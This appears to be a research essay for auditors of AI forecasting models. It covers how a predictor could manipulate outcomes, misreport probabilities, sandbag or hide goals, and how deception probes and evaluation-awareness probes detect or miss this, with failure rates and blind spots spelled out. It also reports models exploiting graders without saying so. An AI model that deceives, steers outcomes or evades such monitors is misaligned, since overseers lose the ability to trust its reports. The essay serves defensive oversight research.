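Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that optimises only the current reward should therefore defect. Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each move, and set it to ignore all future rewards. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

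This happened because the learner usually repeated its previous move. Most of its data on defecting came from defecting twice in a row, which earns −0.5, and most of its data on cooperating from cooperating twice in a row, which earns 0. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting, although switching to defection would have earned more at any single step. There was no population of learners and no reward for planning ahead. An auditor who read only the objective would have expected the learner to defect.

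The auditor should also find out who selected the data and why. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody chose the dataset to make an honest predictor's answers cause a particular outcome, and they do not analyze deliberate attacks of that kind.

### Removing the reward for steering

A developer may want to train a predictor on live questions, where its answers can affect outcomes. Hudson proposes a scoring method that would allow this training but remove the advantage of steering outcomes. Each predictor gives the probability of success for every action a decision-maker might take. The decision-maker then chooses an action, and the predictors are scored only on their forecasts for that action.

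With a single predictor, this arrangement rewards manipulation. Hudson gives an example from Othman and Sandholm, restated here with two safety monitors. Monitor A has a 50% chance of success and monitor B has a 25% chance, and the laboratory will fund whichever the predictor rates higher. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it answers honestly, the laboratory funds A and the expected score is −0.69. If it instead gives A a 20% chance, the laboratory funds B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single predictor when the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best.

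Hudson solves this by using at least two predictors and subtracting the average score of the others from each predictor's score. If two predictors both answer honestly, each scores zero whichever monitor the laboratory funds, so neither gains from making the laboratory choose the more predictable monitor.

The method also makes a shared lie unstable. Suppose both predictors say 20% for A, and the laboratory acts on the more favourable forecast it receives for each monitor. If one predictor switches to the honest 50%, the laboratory funds A. That predictor gains about 0.22 in expected score, and the other loses the same amount. The predictors are in equilibrium when neither can do better by changing its answers alone. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the laboratory picks the best action and receives honest forecasts for it. In a toy environment, this kind of training also reduced manipulation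 that models had already learned.

The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the predictors reach an equilibrium. It also requires forecasts conditional on the action through which the prediction affects the world. This requirement suits a laboratory choosing between monitors better than a newspaper whose readers decide for themselves whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts for monitors that the laboratory doesn't fund receive no score, so the incentive to be honest about them is weak. Hudson's stricter version covers them, but its proof depends heavily on the predictors all knowing the true probabilities.

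Two nearly identical networks might also change their answers together. Their scores would then stay at zero whatever they answered, so the method would neither reward nor penalize a shared lie. Joint scoring also removes only the accuracy benefit of steering outcomes. A predictor that had acquired a preference for monitor B could still accept a lower score to get that monitor funded.

### LawZero's bound

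LawZero's approach keeps the consequences of deployed answers out of training. Bengio and colleagues try to show that such training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They choose a harmful event, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with withholding every answer.

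Training is partly random, because the initial weights and the order of the data vary between runs. At every step of training, the probability that the current predictor is dangerous satisfies

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal predictor's. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band. As an invented example, if no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

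After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The hard part is showing that this product is small.

The argument for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariant training, which treats futures alike when neither the past nor the prior distinguishes them. Write ν(Q′ | Q) for the probability that an update turns predictor Q into Q′, and σ for a permitted shuffle of futures. The condition is

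ν(σQ′ | σQ) = ν(Q′ | Q).

Shuffling the futures in both predictors leaves the probability of the update unchanged, so training cannot select one predictor over another just because it leads to a different but equivalent future. Dangerous predictors could still become more common within a band, but only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something that does affect training, such as accuracy or coherence.

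An auditor can't easily verify this equation, but can look for a simpler safeguard in the code. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective in two. One part finds explanations for the existing data, and the other uses those explanations to forecast consequences. A "stop-gradient" instruction prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. They have not yet analysed whether this is enough to satisfy the formal condition, and how that condition relates to a plain ban on consequence-based signals is also unresolved.

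The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their illustration is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to harm 100 healthy users gradually, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

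0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

This reasoning doesn't cover every kind of outcome-steering. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones, but a predictor needs only one misleading answer to stop the laboratory from funding its monitor. The argument therefore offers little reassurance about a single moderate change to a forecast.

### When one feature causes every error

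Even for harms that need thousands of errors, the illustration depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that 1% of predictors in the band have an internal feature that makes them underestimate risk whenever a user seems to trust the chatbot, and that this feature causes all 10,000 errors. Each error still occurs in 1% of predictors, but the same 1% now make all of them, so the dangerous fraction is 0.01 instead of 10^−20,000. If the harm needed ten independent features, each present in 1% of predictors, the fraction would be 10^−20. The fraction depends on the number of independent causes, which could be far smaller than the number of errors.

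Bengio and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They call the 1% figure illustrative and point out that their theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that show the whole harmful pattern, so it already includes any correlation between errors at initialisation. If training makes such a pattern more common, C_bad has to account for the increase.

This reply saves the theorem but not the illustration, because once errors can share a cause, the huge exponent is no longer a reason to think that R_shell is small. The illustration is also in some tension with the rest of the design. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to be accurate partly because it will learn facts and mechanisms that explain many observations at once. A network that reuses knowledge this way could just as easily repeat one mistake across thousands of questions.

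In an appendix, they give a more detailed bound for each loss band. In simplified notation, the dangerous fraction after training is at most

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of questions on which predictors in the band can differ, Ψ measures how quickly dangerous predictors become rarer as d grows, and N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. K₀ and K allow for any tendency of the initial weights and of training, respectively, to favour dangerous predictors. Since d is enormous, the bound is tiny unless Ψ is tiny too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dΨ can shrink sharply if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary widely without much change in loss. A shared feature with little effect on ordinary accuracy might be one such direction.

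The detailed version also has the advantage of treating each band separately. R_shell depends only on the worst band, which could consist of very poor predictors that are wrong about almost everything, including harm. That band would determine R_shell even though training might leave it almost immediately.

Neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the probability of training a dangerous predictor as extremely small under stated conditions, but also calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. An auditor can use the argument to identify what would have to be true for the starting probability to be low, but it doesn't provide a value for that probability.

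### Could a planner appear without any reward?

A training record can show that nothing rewarded outcome-steering, but it can't rule out that steering arose for another reason. For example, Hudson mentions that a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly when it reaches a setting where it knows its answers can influence events. Byrnes and Hubinger disagreed about a more specific version of this worry in an exchange from the time of GPT-3.

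Byrnes considered a network trained by gradient descent to guess data that already exist, such as the next word of an old document. If the network doesn't yet take account of its effects on the outside world, starting to do so a little won't improve its score, so gradient descent has no improvement to build on. He called this a low-confidence hunch and accepted that the argument is different for a robot trained to run a factory. The robot has to plan in the real world to do its job, so the simplest successful network might be a general planner with some arbitrary goal. A network that only guesses existing data doesn't need such planning, and Byrnes thought it would be simpler without it.

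Hubinger replied that he expected deception mainly because it would be simple, not because training would select for it. He thought gradient descent could find a planner that scored well even if training never rewarded its planning about the outside world. Byrnes suggested a possible opposing argument, that planning may require little beyond abilities that prediction needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. Hubinger agreed that this was basically his objection. Byrnes was inclined to reject it, but without great certainty.

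The disagreement thus depends on how much a predictor would have to add to become a planner. A planner that hides its aim has to work out the honest answer and then decide whether to give it. An honest predictor can skip the decision, which seems to favour Byrnes. But the extra step might be small in a network that already models people's plans and the effects of its own answers, as LawZero wants its predictor to do. Gradient descent may also favour networks that are easy to reach over those with the shortest description, so counting steps isn't enough to resolve the disagreement.

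If Hubinger is right, dangerous predictors could be common among those that training tends to find, and C_bad could be large even if training is perfectly consequence-invariant. Byrnes's argument is a fairly good reason to start from a low probability of planning for a small predictor of football results with a clean training record. An auditor should start from a higher probability for a predictor that can forecast how a funding committee will respond to its own answers, even if its training record is just as clean, because it already has more of what a planner would need.

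## Deception probes and what a negative reading means

A clean training record lowers the probability of outcome-steering, but the auditor still has to examine the network the training produced. The deception probe is a widely studied tool for this. It uses a model's activations to score how likely a response is to be deceptive. It could suit a predictor well because, if the predictor's best estimate for the safety monitor is 0.6 and it returns 0.2, its activations may still contain some trace of the 0.6.

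### Building a deception probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes a much-cited deception probe. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt that probe at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their version shows the choices involved in building one.

They place factual statements after a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that encourages either honesty or deception. They cut the last five words from every statement, which removes the part most likely to show whether it is true. They then record the activations at one layer for the last five remaining tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a classifier, the probe, to tell the honest condition from the deceptive one. To score a new response, they average the probe's output over its tokens, leaving out any written reasoning. They set the threshold so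 that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying many. Kumar (2026) did this for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, and the best layer ranged from 31% to 97% of the way through the network. The choice of tokens can matter even more. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained probes on cases where Llama-3.1-70B deceived users without being told to. Probes using the response tokens had an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.604 for probes using only the last token of the prompt.

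Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on instructed deception and tested it on situations where the model deceived without instruction, such as concealing insider trading. They reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 and a detection rate of at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it didn't affect the AUROC, but it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, so the probe missed about a quarter of the deceptive responses.

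Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber real detections when misreports are rare. Suppose a predictor gives 10,000 forecasts and misreports 20 of them. A probe with the corrected figures would catch about 15 of the 20 and also flag about 100 honest forecasts. An honest predictor would get about 100 flags too, so in practice a negative reading means roughly as many flags as honest answers would produce. The auditor would need to measure that number on forecasts, because a threshold set on replies to ordinary requests may give a different false-alarm rate on questions about banks or safety monitors.

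### A lie told in probabilities

A chatbot lies when it states something that it represents as false. A predictor that gives the monitor a 0.2 probability of working hasn't stated anything plainly false, since the monitor might well fail. It would be lying if its stated probability differed from its internal estimate.

To measure that gap, the auditor needs a reading of the estimate that doesn't pass through the predictor's output. A truth probe could provide one. The auditor trains it on settled statements, labelled true or false, and treats its output on a new statement as the internal estimate r. If q is the stated probability, a natural measure of the gap is the difference in log-odds:

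gap = log(q/(1 − q)) − log(r/(1 − r)).

For q = 0.2 and r = 0.6, the gap is −1.79. An honest predictor read by a perfect probe would have a gap of zero.

The closest existing experiment is in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which makes the forecaster they studied. That model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads a question and some news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives a short answer with a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each answer would turn out to be correct.

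On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, about half the 0.093 for the forecaster's stated probabilities. This error is the average difference between confidence and the share of forecasts that proved correct, with forecasts grouped by confidence. When the forecaster stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The difference between stated probabilities and probe was larger in two general-purpose models, with errors of 0.287 and 0.054 in one and 0.255 and 0.102 in the other.

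This gap between an internal reading and a stated probability isn't good evidence of lying. The probe was trained on outcomes, so its output is what someone with a record of past results could estimate from the activations. The network may never have computed that estimate. The probe was also no better than the forecaster at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758), so its advantage lay in correcting overconfidence. A simple table that replaced "93%" with "70%" could make much of the same correction without access to the network. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, with a model already trained for calibration, adjusting the stated confidence in roughly this way gave a slightly smaller error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

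A gap of the same size on every question is probably miscalibration. It would be more worrying if the gap were small on archived questions and large on questions that decide funding.

Sarfati and colleagues also call their probe a lie detector, based on a different test. They removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the written reasoning didn't change beyond ordinary random variation. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107. The probe is therefore useful for finding reasoning that leaves out what influenced a forecast. But to catch the predictor in the laboratory's case, the auditor needs a probe whose reading stays at 0.6 when the stated probability drops to 0.2. If the reading dropped too, the auditor would see nothing wrong.

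An auditor should record activations at the end of the question, because much of the forecast seems to be in place before the reasoning starts. In the same experiments, a larger version of the forecaster stated nearly the same confidence with and without written reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 on the main test set), and its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of questions. For the smaller version, probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, as good as probes at later positions.

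An auditor can sometimes recover hidden information without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answers YES whenever someone asks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which makes it right exactly half the time. A probe trained on other kinds of argument separated valid conclusions from sabotaged ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO gave 0.887 without a probe. Most of the information was lost only when the model turned its scores into a single word. If a predictor writes its probability as text, an auditor should, before training any probe, save the scores of all the numbers the predictor could have written.

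### What has a truth probe learned to read?

When a predictor answers archived questions honestly, its stated probability is the same as its internal estimate. A probe trained on those questions could have learned to read either one, and testing its accuracy on more of them won't show which.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu demonstrates the problem with a simple game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every test. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies then averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

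An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. This takes as much information as ranking them correctly, so the score is not proof that the model had erased or hidden the truth. With allies, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, the one the model is supposed to give. A probe fitted on allies therefore gets identical labels for both, and the labels cannot determine which of the two it learns to detect. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that scores a as a detector of truth scores 1 − a as a detector of the prescribed answer. The score of 0.006 for truth is therefore an almost perfect 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

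Jayabahu could see the failure because the true bit was known, but an auditor of the laboratory's predictor doesn't know the right probability for the monitor. If the probe has learned to read the answer the predictor is about to give, it will return 0.2 when the predictor states 0.2, and the agreement will look like evidence of honesty.

The remedy is to fit the probe on honest and deceptive cases together, but this requires labelled examples of deception, which an auditor of a predictor lacks. The mixed probes also had about twice as much training data, so Jayabahu can't say how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. And since the prompt stated the bit outright, the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe did no better than chance in the early layers but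 reached 1.000 in later ones, although this model lied to rivals only part of the time. A predictor's estimate takes far more computation than either kind of bit.

Checking the probe on honest cases doesn't solve the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions about deceiving rivals and compared a probe refitted for each instruction with one fitted only once. For one instruction, both probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986.

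A probe can also learn what people would say is true instead of what is true. Suppose the auditor trains it on statements about AI safety methods that expert reviewers have labelled true or false. The experts are usually right, so "this is true" and "experts would call this true" have almost the same labels. A predictor trained on human writing probably represents both, and LawZero's proposed training data separate what people claim from what is true. If experts doubt the monitor but the predictor's own estimate is 0.6, a probe that tracks expert opinion might return 0.2. Its output would then match a false answer of 0.2 and differ from an honest answer of 0.6.

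Alignment researchers use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for this general problem of finding out what a model represents as true when people can't check the answer. It is hardest when human judgement is the only source of labels. Forecasting is easier because events eventually settle many questions, whatever the experts thought. An auditor can include settled questions that most experts got wrong, so that the labels for truth and expert opinion differ. But no such labels exist for a monitor that the laboratory never tested.

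More encouragingly, Jayabahu reports that Mallen and colleagues found in 2024 that probes at middle layers usually track the knowledge encoded in a model, even when researchers fit them only on truthful contexts. In Jayabahu's own experiments, the probes fitted on allies often read the true bit correctly at earlier layers and went wrong only at later ones. An auditor could fit truth probes at many layers and investigate any question where the readings diverge, such as 0.6 at the middle layers and 0.2 at the late ones. A gap like this would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, because later layers also change the estimate for legitimate reasons.

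Like any probe, a truth probe may detect something that has little influence on the model's output. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, even large additions made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful.

### Unfamiliar kinds of deception

An auditor who has no confirmed cases of outcome-steering might tell a copy of the predictor to misreport its estimates, then train a probe on the results. The probe helps only if instructed misreporting resembles the kind that could arise without instructions.

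Luikham's results on Llama-3.1-70B are fairly encouraging about whether probes transfer between spontaneous and instructed deception. A probe trained on spontaneous deception and tested on instructed deception scored an AUROC of 0.999. Training on instructed deception and testing on spontaneous deception, which is what an auditor would need, gave 0.918. The probes did much worse when they also had to identify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed examples correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The study covers a single model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous deception.

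Kumar's tests on Gemma 3 are less hopeful. They used false answers to factual questions, deception in role-play, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Each probe was almost perfect on the kind it was trained on. The results for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, show what happened elsewhere (AUROC):

| Probe trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
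|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Several of these scores are far below 0.5, so the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Kumar retrained the probes at the layers that worked best for the new kinds of deception, but this didn't help on average.

Kumar also found that in 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. In the two model sizes Kumar checked, the probe flagged these answers just as reliably as real lies. The probe had probably learned to detect prompts that call for deception, whether or not the model then deceived. A probe of this kind may therefore miss a predictor that steers outcomes without being told to.

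Kumar also asked the models to answer in unusual styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's. For the largest model, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485, which is no better than guessing. After Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, a new probe scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the fragility, which is partly right. But the new probe also used a different layer, where a probe trained without any of the styles already scored 0.921, so much of the recovery seems to come from the change of layer. An auditor without examples of the unfamiliar case wouldn't know which layer to choose.

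A probe may fail to detect deception even when the model's activations contain the information needed to detect it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained directly on each new dataset scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain information that separates deceptive responses from honest ones.

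Yoo and Skapars then broke the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and asked a language model which ones were likely to matter beyond role-play. A probe restricted to those components improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, without using any data from that test. On sandbagging, it improved only from 0.606 to 0.662. Sandbagging is probably the closest of the three to a predictor giving a worse forecast than it could.

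Another response is to match the probe to the type of deception instead of looking for one universal probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompts used in training. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, although that choice required the test results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knows which type to expect can get some of this gain in advance. This helps an auditor of a predictor, because misreporting a probability is a narrow form of deception.

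A forecast that differs from the predictor's best estimate is also hard to label. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording by AI agents. They get many of their labels by comparing an agent's reports with a record of what it had seen and done. There is no such record of a predictor's best estimate, and a forecast of 0.2 looks the same whether or not it matches that estimate.

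### Hidden goals and a much larger training set

Cooney and colleagues tested probes on deception that comes from training instead of instructions. They made 13 test models, each with a planted hidden behaviour that it mentions in its written reasoning but denies in its answers. For example, one type deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English. They checked that the hidden behaviour appeared in the reasoning so that they would not treat a mere habit as a lie.

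They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on the planted models. A new probe, which reads the activations just as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, and part of the drop came from thresholds that no longer fitted. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favors it because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

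Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie-detection methods are far from supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". A claim that a predictor isn't misreporting its estimates would need similar reliability. The paper's results leave open the weaker hope that lie detectors can be one useful audit tool among several.

Model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on instructed lies as the models became more capable.

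Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a strong reply in *Telling FIBS*. They argue that earlier probes were trained on too little data and read too little of the network. They trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About half the transcripts contain a statement contradicted by something earlier in the transcript or by a well-known fact, such as an assistant's claim that it answered accurately when it plainly hadn't. Their probes read six layers, and the more complex ones also combined information across many tokens. To score a response, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compare the probe's scores for the two.

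In the first experiment, the probes monitored AI agents that had been told to carry out a secret task alongside their ordinary work. In two sets of simulated environments, the best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% at recognising steps that served the secret task. The best language-model monitors that read the agents' actions, but not their reasoning, scored 97.7% and 97.6%. For one agent, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of these steps than a strong monitor. In one of the environments, the probes kept improving with more data, up to the full dataset.

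They then returned to hidden goals, using seven of the planted models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. Two models could deny the same goal in identical words, one truthfully and the other falsely, so the visible text could not distinguish them. Their most complex probe had an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, and of 81% and 83% on two others. These results are far better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but the test included only denials that a monitor reading the reasoning had classified in the expected way.

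However, a simpler method did just as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model if it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method's median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. An auditor could similarly give a predictor the statement "The previous answer was the predictor's best estimate" and compare the probabilities it returns across many questions. These probabilities are still only outputs, so a good result would be weak evidence by itself, but a suspicious one would be worth following up.

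In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the probe did unusually poorly on a model that does badly at mathematics on purpose, with an AUROC of only 63%. They suggest that the model may not represent itself as having this aim when someone merely asks about it. In support, they found that the AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. If they are right, the probe worked properly but still gave little warning about a model that researchers had trained to underperform.

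The researchers planted a goal in a model of their own, which directs business customers to a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials with a 2% false-alarm rate. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged 2%, no more than the false-alarm rate. A negative reading from free users was therefore no evidence about how the model behaved with business customers. An auditor of the laboratory's predictor would have to run the probe on questions that appear to come from the funding committee as well as on automated tests.

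### Misleading forecasts that contain no lie

All these probes test for a mismatch between what a network represents and what it states, or for signs that usually accompany one. A predictor can steer outcomes without producing such a mismatch.

If the predictor publishes a 98% chance that the bank will fail because failure is easier to predict, that forecast is still truthful, since its internal estimate, given that the forecast is published, is also 98%. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading but true statements from what their probes cover.

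Steering could also happen before the predictor forms an estimate. Suppose training has made it give less weight to favourable evidence about a safety monitor whenever the question mentions a funding decision. It would estimate 0.2 and report 0.2. An even-handed reading of the evidence would give 0.6, but a probe can't recover that estimate because the network never made it. A probe trained on outcomes might still return something closer to 0.6 if the underweighted evidence remains in the activations, but the auditor would have to work out whether the gap came from steering or ordinary error.

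| What the predictor does | Internal estimate | Stated probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its best estimate for the monitor | 0.60 | 0.60 | no |
| Misreports that estimate to affect funding | 0.60 | 0.20 | yes |
| Weighs evidence differently when funding is at stake | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| Picks the more predictable answer for the bank | 0.98 | 0.98 | no |

A perfect reading of the internal estimate would therefore expose deliberate misreporting but miss the other two kinds of steering. A real probe would catch less, because it has been shown to work only on deception similar to its training and test examples. Research surveyed by Kumar shows that developers can also train models in ways that defeat probes.

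After a negative reading, the laboratory's auditor could reasonably write: "We instructed copies of the predictor to misreport their estimates on questions about AI safety methods, and the probe caught 73% of the misreported answers with 1% false alarms. On similar questions without those instructions, it flagged no more answers than we would expect from false alarms." This is evidence against frequent misreporting of the kind the auditor tested. If the predictor had misreported only its answer about the monitor, the probe would have had one chance to catch it, and the auditor could not have distinguished that one flag from the false alarms.

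## Testing whether answers depend on who is reading or grading

A predictor that misled the funding committee but answered automated tests honestly would need some internal difference between the two situations. Researchers study this as **evaluation awareness**, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being used. A related concept is **grader awareness**, a model's internal representation of whether its output will be scored, and by what standard. Representing that a question will be scored against a settled outcome isn't worrying in itself, because the predictor's best estimate also earns the best expected score.

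### Finding a representation of being tested

The usual method starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in their stated context. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 such pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user", and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each pair, they subtracted the evaluation prompt's last-token activations from the real-user prompt's, then averaged the 16 differences to get a direction v. A new prompt with activations a gets the score a·v/|v|, where |v| is the length of v. A low score means that the activations are towards the evaluation end of this direction.

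The test covered six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probe had to separate real chatbot conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7, which is a modest score. At several other layers the AUROC fell below 0.5, so an auditor who chose one of those layers could draw the opposite conclusion.

The two sets of test prompts also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think the probe is unlikely to track these differences, because their 16 pairs hold them fixed. But Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, cautions that prompt format can produce this kind of probe result, and recommends several complementary measurements.

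Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the models wrote anything about being tested. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation). At least 93.9% of every model's replies scored 0. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the reply would mention a test. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models random directions did at least as well. This may be partly because the data varied so little, since all the prompts came from one benchmark and nearly all the replies scored 0.

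Next they added the probe's direction to the activations of four models as the models wrote. Pushing towards the evaluation side raised the average score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and some settings produced empty replies. So adding a direction can change what a model writes even if that direction barely predicts the writing. But the largest pushes were about as long as a typical activation vector, which moves a network far from its ordinary states.

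An auditor therefore has to distinguish whether a predictor represents who is reading or grading, whether its output mentions them, and whether that representation controls its answer. If the predictor returns only a number, the auditor has no text to check for such a mention.

### Audience as well as evaluation

The laboratory needs a finer distinction than "test or real use", because the predictor could also distinguish between readers. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It tests for six states grouped under the term "functional metacognition", meaning internal variables about the model's own situation. Two of them are evaluation awareness ("Your answer will be scored for correctness" against "A friend is asking you this casually") and the expertise of the audience (a PhD researcher against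 a five-year-old). For each state, the study used 200 pairs of prompts, with each pair framing the same question in two ways.

In the Qwen3 family, probes for evaluation awareness were right 71% of the time in the smallest model, 86% in the 14-billion-parameter model, and 100% in the two largest. For audience expertise, the figures were 55%, 83%, 99% and 100%, in the same order. The prompts state the context outright, so even probes with perfect scores may just be detecting the wording. Probes for two of the other states were already right at least 95% of the time after the first layer of one large model, before the network had done much processing of the text.

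Li and colleagues then added or subtracted each probe's direction during a run. Strengthening "self-assessed capability" in the 14-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 25% to 44%. Strengthening evaluation awareness in the same model made its answers more informal, though one might expect a model taking a test to be more formal. Changing the audience expertise direction did almost nothing, and Li and colleagues describe that state as encoded but "read-only".

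The last conclusion seems too strong. They also report that the framings measurably changed the models' output, so information about the audience presumably affected it somehow. Their intervention used one direction at one layer, with a vector of length one, which may be very small next to the activations. Heidari and colleagues scaled theirs to the size of the activations. If an auditor finds the reader's identity in the network and intervening on it leaves the forecast unchanged, the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place.

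### What developers find in their own models

Developers of the most capable models now look for these representations before release and report the results in system cards, the technical documents published with a new model. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized".

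Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarised the card, reports that in coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high, about 24% of training episodes carried hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model actively exploited it. The model almost never mentioned this in writing, so only interpretability tools revealed it. According to the summary, the awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through extra hedging, but did not change the code. This is fairly reassuring for a coding assistant but would be less so for a predictor, because hedging a probability from 0.8 to 0.6 changes the answer.

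*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a white-box awareness rate of about 29%. It suggests that behaviour in the other 71% of audit scenarios is a more reliable signal, which is sensible only to the extent that the tool detects most of the awareness. Measures of awareness can conflict even when a model expresses it openly. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's card, notes that one measure of verbalised awareness had risen since recent models while another pointed the other way.

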